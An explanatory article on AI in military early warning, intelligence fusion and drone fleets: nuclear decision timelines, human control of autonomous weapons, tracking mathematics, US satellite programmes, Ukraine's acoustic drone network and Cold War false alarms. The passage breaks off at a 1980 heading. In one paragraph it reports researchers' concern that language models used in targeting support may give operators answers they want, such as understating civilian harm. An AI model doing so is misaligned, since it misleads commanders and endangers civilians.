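# Artificial intelligence in military early warning and drone fleets

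## Early warning, drone fleets and the people who control them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to turn sensor data into warnings of attack, to combine intelligence for commanders, and to direct groups of drones. An early-warning network combines satellites, radars and other sensors with the software and staff needed to determine whether an attack is under way. An intelligence platform combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and other reports into one picture that commanders search for targets and threats. A drone fleet is a group of uncrewed vehicles with a joint task. It is a swarm if the vehicles coordinate with one another instead of each following a separate operator. Command and control, meaning the people, procedures and software through which commanders direct forces, connects these systems.

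Some of the networks are very large. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command, a briefing for the US Congress, cites an estimate that the president's control of nuclear weapons relies on 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, including those for missile warning.

### From sensor to action

Every system in this field carries out some part of the same process. A sensor registers heat, a radar echo or a radio signal. Software joins successive readings into a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position, speed and identity. If the track looks like an attack, staff or software issue a warning. Someone with authority decides how to respond, and then a weapon fires, a siren sounds or an aircraft takes off.

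In a Russian missile attack, the United States would go through the whole chain in under half an hour. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair (2019) gives the timing of each step. About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the rocket's hot plume; the engines burn for four to seven minutes. The data go at once to warning teams at NORAD (the joint US and Canadian aerospace command), US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, and the Pentagon. By minute four, the teams must report no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America. If they report medium or high confidence, officers alert the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach. At about minute nine, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses.

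Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. The warning teams then confirm the attack, and computers update the predicted impact areas. The president has until about minute 17 to decide. The Pentagon's war room then checks the president's identity by code and transmits the order. The launch crews authenticate it, and the first land-based missiles leave their silos at about minute 22. Russian warheads start to land five to eight minutes later.

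Blair's timeline is one expert's reconstruction, not an official schedule. In it, the briefing can begin before any ground radar has detected a missile, so the president may have only satellite data in the first minutes. The chain also can't start unless sensors detect the attack, and Blair thought that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the US coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

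An early-warning network uses sensors to detect threats, and its role ends when it issues a warning. An intelligence platform processes data from other units' sensors to inform a commander's decision. Ukraine's Delta command system does this with an attached AI platform named Avengers. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in drone and camera feeds, while people validate the targets and allocate munitions. A drone fleet carries both sensors and weapons, in the form of cameras and warheads. If the drones also have target-recognition software, a single drone can perform every step from detection to attack.

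### The time available for a decision

The time between a warning and an impact varies from seconds to hours, and the published figures are measured from different starting points. The nuclear figures below, from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces, cover the time from launch to impact. The rocket figures, from the Embassy of Israel's *You Have 15 Seconds to Take Cover, Run!* and a list of siren times in The Jerusalem Post, cover the time from siren to impact. The drone figure, from The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Missile Assault on Israel*, is the flight time between Iran and Israel.

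| Weapon | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, Russia to the United States | Around 30 minutes, of which the president has less than 10 to decide | Congressional Research Service |
| Submarine-launched missile, fired near the US coast | Perhaps 15 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Short-range rocket from Gaza | About 15 seconds in towns beside Gaza | Embassy of Israel |
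| | 90 seconds in Tel Aviv | The Jerusalem Post |
| Slow attack drone, Iran to Israel | Up to nine hours | The Iran Primer |

The president would have less time to decide than the submarine row suggests. In Blair's sequence, nine minutes pass before the briefing and another five between the president's choice and the first US launch. Those 14 minutes would take up nearly the whole flight of a submarine-launched missile, so the president would have about a minute to think unless the staff shortened some steps.

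This time pressure arises only if the president wants to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The president can wait instead, because bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis and missiles on submarines might survive a strike. Analysts disagree about whether to keep the option of launching on warning. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics point to several false warnings the United States received during the Cold War, any of which could have led to nuclear war if a president had acted on it within the half hour. Defenders reply, in the same account, that a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out Russian attack, and that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

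For rockets, the siren times measure how long residents have to reach shelter, and a defending battery may have more time to respond. Israel National News reports that Israeli systems detect launches from Lebanon 15 to 90 seconds before the siren sounds. Commanders can also gain time by accepting less certainty. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examines a partly redacted US instruction on missile warning and finds that regional US warning follows a doctrine that tolerates possible false warnings to alert forces sooner.

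A defender can use only the part of a drone's nine-hour flight that remains after detection, and a drone launched from closer in arrives much sooner. Cruise missiles cover the same distance from Iran in about two hours, and newer ballistic missiles in about 12 minutes. A defender may face all three in one attack. In April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones at Israel together with cruise and ballistic missiles. Some analysts cited in Axios' *How Israel's high-tech defenses beat back Iran's drone and missile barrage* (2024) believe Iran wanted the slow drones to exhaust the defences before the fast missiles arrived.

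### Three degrees of human control

Military writers describe human control by a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

A system with a human in the loop cannot take a given action until a person approves it. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself. But its operator decides whether to attack, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive recounted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

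With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, a drone that destroys incoming Russian drones, does not need approval for each interception. The case for this arrangement is speed. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass drone attack, waiting for a person to approve every shot can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules people set beforehand.

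When humans are out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack after launch. The usual example is Israel's Harpy drone, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. A newer example is the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets while jamming cuts off its radio.

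The same hardware can be used in more than one of these positions. Anduril markets the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but its users reportedly keep the operator in the loop. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling from a weapon's design how an army used it. According to a 2021 United Nations report, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones may have attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to any operator. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator performs the drone's strike missions.

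### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. If the operator walks away, an autonomous weapon can still attack, but a decision-support system's recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it.

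What the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons fall between the two. They attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main US policy on the subject, allows such a weapon to find, track, identify and rank possible targets, decide when to fire and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses the target. A "specific target group" might be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class such as every tank of one model.

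That boundary can be unclear in practice. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a swarm against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is uncertain whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks, because the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

Sources also differ on whether a supervised weapon counts as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons uses "autonomous" for weapons with a human out of the loop, as distinct from human-supervised weapons. The Pentagon's glossary classes supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon because they can attack without further input, even though an operator can stop them. By that definition, the Octopus is an autonomous weapon, as are air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes.

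The directive does not cover decision-support systems, because it excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how such software might work. Analysts ask it to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already nearby. The software offers one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the greater risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

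A person decides at every stage of this example. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this safeguard is weaker than it appears, because the software has already selected and ranked the targets the analyst sees, and people under time pressure can hardly check the result. Ukrainian officials, by contrast, describe Avengers as a filter for human judgment, not a replacement for it. The volume gives some reason to doubt this, because at its maximum rate Avengers would produce more than one identification a minute, day and night. Whether that overwhelms the reviewers depends on how many there are and how many identifications lead to a strike, neither of which can be worked out from the weekly total.

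Early-warning networks count as decision support because they do not fire weapons. Governments have nonetheless limited AI's role in the decision that follows a nuclear warning. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, as the retired US general Jack Shanahan recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025).

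### Fixed rules, machine learning and language models

Autonomy does not require AI. When the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023, an official told Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that not all autonomous weapons would use AI. Much military automation follows fixed rules, such as sounding an alarm if an object's predicted path ends inside a defended area. Engineers can read such a rule and work out in advance what it will do, but the rule fails if its writers' assumptions are wrong.

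In machine learning, developers teach a model to recognise a tank by showing it many labelled images instead of writing explicit rules. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This suits tasks that people do easily but cannot put into rules, such as picking out a camouflaged vehicle in drone video. Its typical weakness is distribution shift, where conditions in use differ from the training data, such as when there is snow on the ground but every training image showed summer.

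Language models are machine-learning models trained on huge amounts of text. They can summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans, so their main military use is to support decisions. Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, an intelligence platform from the US company Palantir. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such models may give answers that operators want to hear, for example by understating civilian harm. Researchers have seen this tendency in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways are inferring that it may also occur in military operations, where it has not been documented.

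A single operation can combine human control with automation. In June 2025, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in a mission named Spiderweb. Operators chose the final targets on their screens. Onboard software used computer vision to identify targets and corrected a drone's flight path after the drone lost its radio signal.

Automation in this field is about as old as the digital computer. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Lincoln Laboratory in 1951 to develop an air defence system for the United States. From 1953 its engineers tested a prototype that sent radar data over telephone lines to a computer in Cambridge, first with simulated raids and later with US bombers standing in for Soviet ones. The first centre of the full system, SAGE, opened in 1958. SAGE merged data from many radar sites into a single picture of the airspace, directed the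 response to a possible Soviet air attack, and stayed in service into the 1980s. Nuclear forces also adopted automation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) describes automation and AI as integral to nuclear weapons operations for decades. Machine learning introduced a different kind of software in the 2010s. Neural networks became good enough at recognising images that the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply them to drone video.

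## How sensor data become a missile or drone warning

A warning starts as a small change in a measurement, such as a few brighter pixels in an infrared image, a radar echo or the sound of an engine picked up by a microphone. Software and staff then detect a possible object, match it with earlier detections, estimate its path, work out what it is, look for it with a second kind of sensor and judge whether it is part of an attack. Much of this process still relies on signal-processing methods that predate modern AI. Machine learning can help most with picking out dim objects against a cluttered background and recognising what they are.

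### Detecting an object

An infrared satellite carries a chip called a focal plane array, which turns infrared radiation into electrical signals to form an image. A missile's exhaust plume appears as a bright spot, but so do other heat sources. The sensors on the oldest US warning satellites picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions, according to Albon's *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (2026).

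Software subtracts the expected background from each image and counts any pixel whose remaining brightness exceeds a threshold as a detection. A lower threshold catches dimmer missiles but also lets through more noise. Radar software applies a similar test to echoes. The delay between pulse and echo gives the object's distance, at 150 kilometres for each thousandth of a second. The change in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the radar.

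The background is easier to subtract from images taken in geosynchronous orbit than from those taken in low orbit. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, stays above the same part of the Earth, so the scene below it changes slowly. A satellite in low orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes, so clouds, coasts and sunlit water move quickly through its view. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a new US low-orbit network in *Missile Warning Satellites* (January 2026). In the report, Pentagon officials call detection in heavy clutter the most uncertain aspect of the network's tracking satellites.

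A conventional filter removes background patterns that engineers have described mathematically. A neural network can learn from recorded images what cloud edges and glints look like, and it may detect a dim target that a conventional filter would discard. But if the terrain differs from the terrain in those images, a problem known as distribution shift, the network may mistake it for a target or miss a real one.

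### Building a track

One bright pixel is weak evidence of a missile, because noise often crosses the detection threshold somewhere in an image with many pixels. A real missile produces a series of detections that line up. For each existing track, the software predicts where the object should appear next and draws a region, called a gate, around that point. A detection inside the gate probably belongs to the track, and a detection outside every gate may start a new track. If two objects fly close together, a single detection can fit both tracks. The software may then keep both possibilities until later readings show which is correct.

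To update a track, most systems use some version of the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter combines a prediction with a new measurement and gives more weight to whichever is more certain:

**new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)**

In the simplest case, where the filter estimates a single number, K lies between 0 and 1. It equals the prediction's variance (the square of its typical error) divided by the sum of the prediction's and the measurement's variances. Suppose the filter predicts that an object is 100 kilometres away, with a typical error of 2 kilometres, and the radar measures 103 kilometres, with a typical error of 1 kilometre. The variances are 4 and 1, so K is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 102.4 kilometres. Its typical error is about 0.9 kilometres, smaller than the prediction's or the measurement's. The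 filter then uses the object's estimated speed to predict its next position, and the cycle repeats.

Each prediction depends on a model of how the object moves. Such models work well for a ballistic missile, which coasts along a predictable path once its engines stop. A hypersonic weapon flies at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre inside the atmosphere, which GAO notes makes established tracking techniques less effective. Engineers can run several filters at once, each with a different model of motion, and favour the one that currently fits best. Machine learning can help predict manoeuvres or set the filter's assumptions about error, but the update is still ordinary arithmetic.

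A single infrared camera measures direction but not distance, so the new US low-orbit satellites produce two-dimensional tracks, which contain the missile's position in the camera's view, its motion and its brightness. Ground software combines the tracks of satellites that see the same object from different angles into a three-dimensional track. The software can then work out where a ballistic missile came from and where it will land.

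### Identifying and confirming an attack

Conventional software identifies a missile by comparing its brightness over time, the length of its burn and its launch site with a library of known types. A machine-learning classifier learns how missile types differ from labelled recordings, and can use combinations of features that nobody specified. But it needs examples, and a country can seldom record its adversary's newest missile in flight. Developers can add simulated launches, but the classifier's accuracy then depends on how realistic the simulation is.

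Checking a detection with a second kind of sensor guards against errors in the first. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may look like a missile's exhaust plume in an infrared image, but radar will not show it as an object climbing into space. Software compares the two mostly by checking whether the object on radar is where the satellite track predicts.

People make the final assessment. When the US warning teams choose a confidence level, they can consider things that no sensor measures, such as whether Russia announced a test or whether anyone would start a war with as few missiles as were detected. A model could add a probability, but nobody could check it against past nuclear attacks on the United States, because there have been none.

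### FORGE

The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) is the US Space Force's new ground system for processing missile-warning data. *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an article by Sodders from the service's acquisition arm, describes its four parts: a framework of hardware and basic software, data-processing applications, command and control of the satellites, and ground stations. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who managed the programme, told Sodders that the older system could not process the amount of data the new satellites will send.

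The first contract dates from August 2020. SciTec won the contract for the processing applications in August 2022, after a 12-month prototype competition. In 2023, GAO found that key pieces might not be ready until after 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2025), and a restructuring that year broke the work into more manageable parts (Breaking Defense, 2025).

On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted those applications into operation, on hardware it had accepted in April 2024. Space Operations Command, the squadron's parent organisation at the time, described the change as an advance in the speed, accuracy and cyber-resilience of missile warning. The squadron's centre covers regional events, such as launches in a theatre of war. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron runs the round-the-clock national warning mission, which FORGE will support by early 2027, according to Sodders.

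SciTec makes the strongest claims for AI. In an October 2025 press release, Matt McHugh, one of the company's directors, says FORGE has "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every level of the software (SciTec, 2025). He says this, along with new image processing and signal detection, makes the system far more sensitive, so that it can detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them for longer.

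The Space Force has confirmed only part of that. Space Systems Command, which bought the software, also reports better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection. Neither command mentions AI in its announcement, and none of the three releases includes a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a measured comparison with the old system. Both commands also have an interest in the programme's success, so their praise can't replace an independent test. Outsiders can be confident that the software is in use, but they don't know how much it improves warning or how much of any improvement comes from machine learning rather than better conventional processing.

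SciTec has since become part of the space company Firefly Aerospace and won further work. In May 2026, Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced an Air Force research contract to use deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers, to detect and track targets on small, low-power processors. The contract is for research and development, so it does not show that such networks already run on warning satellites. In August, Firefly Aerospace (2026) announced a contract of nearly $94 million to digitise ground-based radars. The company also says in Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite* that FORGE has begun to process data from a wide-view satellite launched in 2022.

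The Space Force also wants FORGE to combine satellite data with ground radar data. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, another official in the programme, told Sodders that staff could then match a satellite detection with radar data. This should give better tracks. But combining the data could weaken the protection of having two kinds of sensor, because a fault in the shared software might corrupt both sets of data or match them wrongly. The risk will depend on how separate the Space Force keeps the two processing chains and whether the warning teams can still see each sensor's own report.

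### The new satellites

The United States is replacing a few large satellites in high orbits with many more satellites in a mixture of orbits. The table shows the status of this change in early October 2026. Most of its figures come from GAO. The launch count comes from Wall (2026), *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military after 5-day delay*, and the details of the medium-orbit satellites come from Space Systems Command's *USSF’s Resilient Missile Warning Program Achieves Critical Design Milestone*.

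| Constellation | Orbit | Satellites | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program | Geosynchronous | 23 | Last two retired in September 2026 |
| Space Based Infrared System | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 10, including sensors on host satellites | In service since 2011 |
| Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 4 planned | First launch planned for 2026 |
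| Resilient Missile Warning and Tracking | Medium | 24 to 36 planned | First launch planned for 2026; 10 satellites of the second batch have passed design review |
| Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture | Low | 616 planned in three batches, including relay satellites | 84 relay satellites of the first operational batch launched |

The low-orbit network is the most ambitious. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, plans to order a new batch of satellites, or tranche, every two years and to replace each satellite after about five. The Pentagon expects to spend nearly $35 billion on the network through fiscal year 2029. Satellites closer to Earth have a better chance of tracking a hypersonic weapon, and an enemy would have to destroy many of them to blind the network. The network needs many satellites because each one sees a given area for only about 10 minutes. GAO cites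 an estimate that 72 low-orbit satellites cover about as much of the Earth as four in geosynchronous orbit.

GAO's central finding is that the agency overestimates how mature the technology is. The agency said that tracking satellites had been demonstrated before it began the first two operational tranches. GAO calls this inaccurate because three of the four companies involved had never demonstrated such a satellite in low orbit, and the fourth was still demonstrating its design.

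The demonstration tranche, which the agency began launching in 2023, produced modest results. Its satellites detected missile launches only when an operator told them when to record. They recorded for 10 minutes, and the raw data took days to reach the ground. To keep to the schedule, one sensor maker launched its satellites without the software for onboard processing, and the first of them received it in March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit. GAO concluded that nobody had yet shown that the network could produce the timely, accurate tracks needed against hypersonic weapons. However, the agency says that the satellites followed a short-range ballistic missile for its whole flight, and that contractors have repeatedly demonstrated clutter suppression from low orbit against a range of targets.

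The network also has to move its data. Satellites will pass target tracks to one another by laser, but by July 2025 only two of the four demonstration contractors had linked their satellites in space, and both used laser terminals from the same supplier. On the ground, each satellite maker's control system must connect to a common one. The ground contractor compared these systems to railway tracks that different companies had built and that failed to line up. Raytheon gave up a contract for seven tracking satellites after it underestimated the software needed, including software that lets a satellite work on its own when it loses its network connection.

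Some military users knew little about these problems. Officials told GAO they had learned of the programme's progress from public social media posts, such as the agency's on LinkedIn. The Pentagon accepted five of GAO's six recommendations, including one to assess the readiness of critical technologies, and partly accepted the sixth.

The schedule has since slipped further. In January, the agency expected to start launching the first operational tracking satellites in May 2026. By 10 October, it had launched 84 relay satellites but none of the 28 tracking satellites in that tranche, based on totals in Wall's account and ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. ExecutiveGov reports that the tranche should provide a first missile-warning capability from 2027. Aviation Week's *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats* reports that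 the agency has meanwhile ordered 36 more warning, tracking and missile-defence satellites.

The high-orbit replacements are also late. Albon (2025), in *Space Force’s first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*, reported that the first launch had moved to 2026. In October 2026, the Space Force was still preparing to field the new generation. For now, the US relies mainly on the Space Based Infrared System for warning from space.

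### The request for a threat "synthesis engine"

The Pentagon is also looking for AI that would work across all these sensors. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The software should combine radar and other sensor feeds, live video, satellite images, map data and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. According to the unit, existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart, track emerging threats and keep models of threats up to date.

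Under the request, the software must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. A few seconds could matter a great deal against a short-range rocket, but would make little difference against an intercontinental missile. The software should handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. Thirty megabytes a minute is about 4 megabits a second, roughly one compressed high-definition video stream, which suggests that the software would mostly receive data that other systems had already processed.

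The engine would produce alerts with confidence scores. These scores help only if they are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten alerts scored at 90 per cent are real. Developers can test calibration on common events, such as satellite manoeuvres and missile tests, but not on a large surprise attack, where an error would do the most harm. Peck writes that companies must show significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems, but gives no maximum false alarm rate.

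The alerts may feed "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", and the software should be able to send data straight to other machines to drive automated command and control. "Automated workflows" could cover anything from turning a camera towards a suspicious object to preparing an interceptor. The requested product could work without an analyst, but the request leaves the choice of how to use it for later and does not amount to a decision to let software fire weapons. Companies had until 24 September to respond, so there is no performance to judge yet.

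### Listening for drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has to detect long-range attack drones, which fly low and slowly, give off little heat compared with a rocket, and arrive in large numbers most weeks. Radars can lose them behind hills and buildings, and Ukraine has too few radars to cover the whole country at low altitude. But the drones' piston engines are loud, so Ukrainian engineers built Sky Fortress, a network of microphones and mobile phones mounted on poles, to pick up the sound.

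General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, put the size of the Sky Fortress network at about 8,000 sensors in February 2024 and almost 10,000 that July, at $400 to $500 each. At those prices, 10,000 sensors would cost $4 million to $5 million, less than half the $14 million average that ExecutiveGov gives for one US relay satellite. The comparison leaves out the cost of Sky Fortress's software, communications and upkeep.

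The processing steps for drones resemble those for missiles. Software running on each acoustic sensor, or on a computer that receives its data, tries to pick out the sound of a drone engine from wind and traffic noise. When several sensors detect the same drone, a central system can combine their reports into a track and send it to mobile gun crews' tablets. Sound from a drone 3 kilometres away takes about nine seconds to reach a microphone, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour moves more than 400 metres in that time. The tracking software has to allow for this delay, which is negligible for radar.

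The common picture also includes data from other sources, such as radars and members of the public. Since 2022, Ukrainians have used the ePPO app to report drones and missiles they see or hear by pointing a phone towards them and pressing a button. A single report is weak evidence, but many reports from different places can show the route of a drone or missile.

Hecker said that in one raid Ukrainian crews shot down 80 of 84 drones, and that the gunners needed only about six hours of training. This result is encouraging, but it reflects the whole defence in a single raid, which Hecker, an admirer of the system, chose as an example. It does not show what share of drones the microphones detected, how often they raised false alarms, or how they performed in bad weather. The microphones will do worse against drones that fly high or have quieter engines.

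Drone detection is probably an easier task for machine learning than nuclear warning. Frequent raids supply fresh recordings of real drones, and developers soon find out whether a detection was right because crews see the drone or find its wreckage. When Russia changes a drone's engine, developers can retrain the software on the new sound. A false drone report may send a gun crew to the wrong field, which is less serious than a false nuclear warning that could reach a president.

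### Russia and China

Like the United States, both countries combine infrared satellites with ground radars, but outsiders know much less about how well their systems work. Russia began launching its current Tundra warning satellites in November 2015 and had launched six by the end of 2022. Its previous satellites had already failed, so for much of 2015 it had only ground radars to warn of an attack. Those radars, including the newer Voronezh series, cover the approaches to the country but can detect a missile only after it rises above the horizon, which gives less warning than a satellite that detects the launch. They are also vulnerable to attack, and in May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Voronezh radar near Armavir in southern Russia.

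China has built its system more recently, with Russian help that President Vladimir Putin announced in 2019. The Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress on China's military describes infrared satellites that can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, with an alert reaching a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the alert. This sequence is close to the US one in Blair's timeline, though the Chinese times are US estimates of what the system can do. Neither the Chinese nor the Russian government has published enough about its software to show whether its missile warning uses machine learning.

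## Why warning systems raise false alarms

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. Engineers can make either mistake rarer by changing the detection threshold, but the other mistake then becomes more common unless they also improve the sensors or software.

### Setting the threshold

In an invented example, software scores every infrared event by how much it resembles a missile launch. Harmless events score 0 on average and real launches score 6, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the software reports every event that scores above 4, it misses 2.3 per cent of launches and wrongly reports about one harmless event in 32,000. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts false reports to about one harmless event in 3.5 million, but the software then misses 16 per cent of launches.

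A warning system can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks only if its readings of real attacks overlap less with its readings of harmless events. That requires a better sensor, a second source of information, or software that extracts more from the same data. Developers hope machine learning will provide such software.

The United States has favoured sensitivity and relied on staff to assess what the sensors detect. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the balance between missing launches and overloading the system as a continuing problem. Officers at the command posts held 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. They held about two a week, and none of the detections was an attack. Over the same 18 months, the officers also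 held 3,703 routine conferences about other detections or changes to the sensors.

If the commander of NORAD thought a threat was possible, a second type of conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater list four of these in 1979 and 1980. One followed a false radar report of a launch, caused by an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Another followed a Soviet exercise with real missiles, one of which seemed at first to be heading for North America. Computer and communications failures caused the other two. The final type of conference, which would have included the president, had never taken place.

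In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) judged that the Russian network could detect a massive attack but was less reliable at detecting smaller launches.

### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. How likely an alarm is to be real depends on both the system's accuracy and the base rate, which is how often attacks happen. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

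Suppose satellites register 36,500 harmless infrared events a year, or 100 a day, and software mistakes 1 in 100,000 of them for an attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 in any year, and that the system would detect 99 per cent of attacks. The expected numbers of alarms per year are then:

**false alarms = 36,500 × 1/100,000 = 0.365**

**real alarms = 1/1,000 × 0.99 = 0.00099**

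**share of alarms that are real = 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.365) ≈ 0.3%**

The software classifies 99.999 per cent of harmless events correctly, yet about 369 of every 370 alarms are false. Raising the share of attacks it detects from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change this. A second sensor can greatly reduce the proportion of false alarms, depending on how often it wrongly confirms the first sensor's false alarms. The table assumes that the second sensor confirms every real attack the first one detects.

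| Second sensor | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years | About 0.3% |
| Independent: wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false alarms | 2,740 years | About 73% |
| Shares causes of error: wrongly confirms 1 in 10 | 27 years | About 2.6% |

A second sensor that wrongly confirms 1 in 10 of the first sensor's false alarms may be just as accurate on its own as one that wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000. It confirms more of them because whatever misled the first sensor, such as a fault in software that both use, often misleads the second too.

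The results also depend on the yearly chance of attack, which nobody knows. If it rose to 1 in 10 during a crisis, about 21 per cent of alarms from a single sensor would be real. Officers would be right to take an alarm more seriously then, but most alarms would still be false, and acting on one would be more dangerous.

The calculation treats an attack as a single event. But a country trying to destroy another's nuclear forces would probably launch hundreds of missiles, so an alarm that shows only a few is less likely to be real than calculated here.

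### 1979: a test scenario on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack, used to test the computers, had entered the live warning display. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the data were false, so they began the procedures for a mass attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command US forces in a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The main official account is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos that includes a report from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Jimmy Carter.

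Officers caught the error by comparing NORAD's display with data that came straight from the sensors. The Pentagon's war room and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, received some of these data as well as NORAD's processed picture. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the two conflicted. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officials concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack.

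Test software had somehow passed its data to the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls this a distortion. The collection also repeats a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski and published it in 1996, so it is weaker evidence than the memos of the time.

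Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring overall, because people had been able to override the computers' mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials learned too little. He argues that the same error could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, and that officials blamed small components and individuals for faults in the system's design. His view is supported by the fact that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but did not get one because funds were lacking. After the alarm, it acquired a separate test site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

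The Soviet Union had made similar mistakes. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes one from January 1978, when a senior party official visited a radar site in the Far East. To show the official how the system worked, the unit's commander ran its computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The command centre of the early-warning forces cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the system treated the path of a US missile used for calibration as a real attack.

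### 1980: a faulty chip

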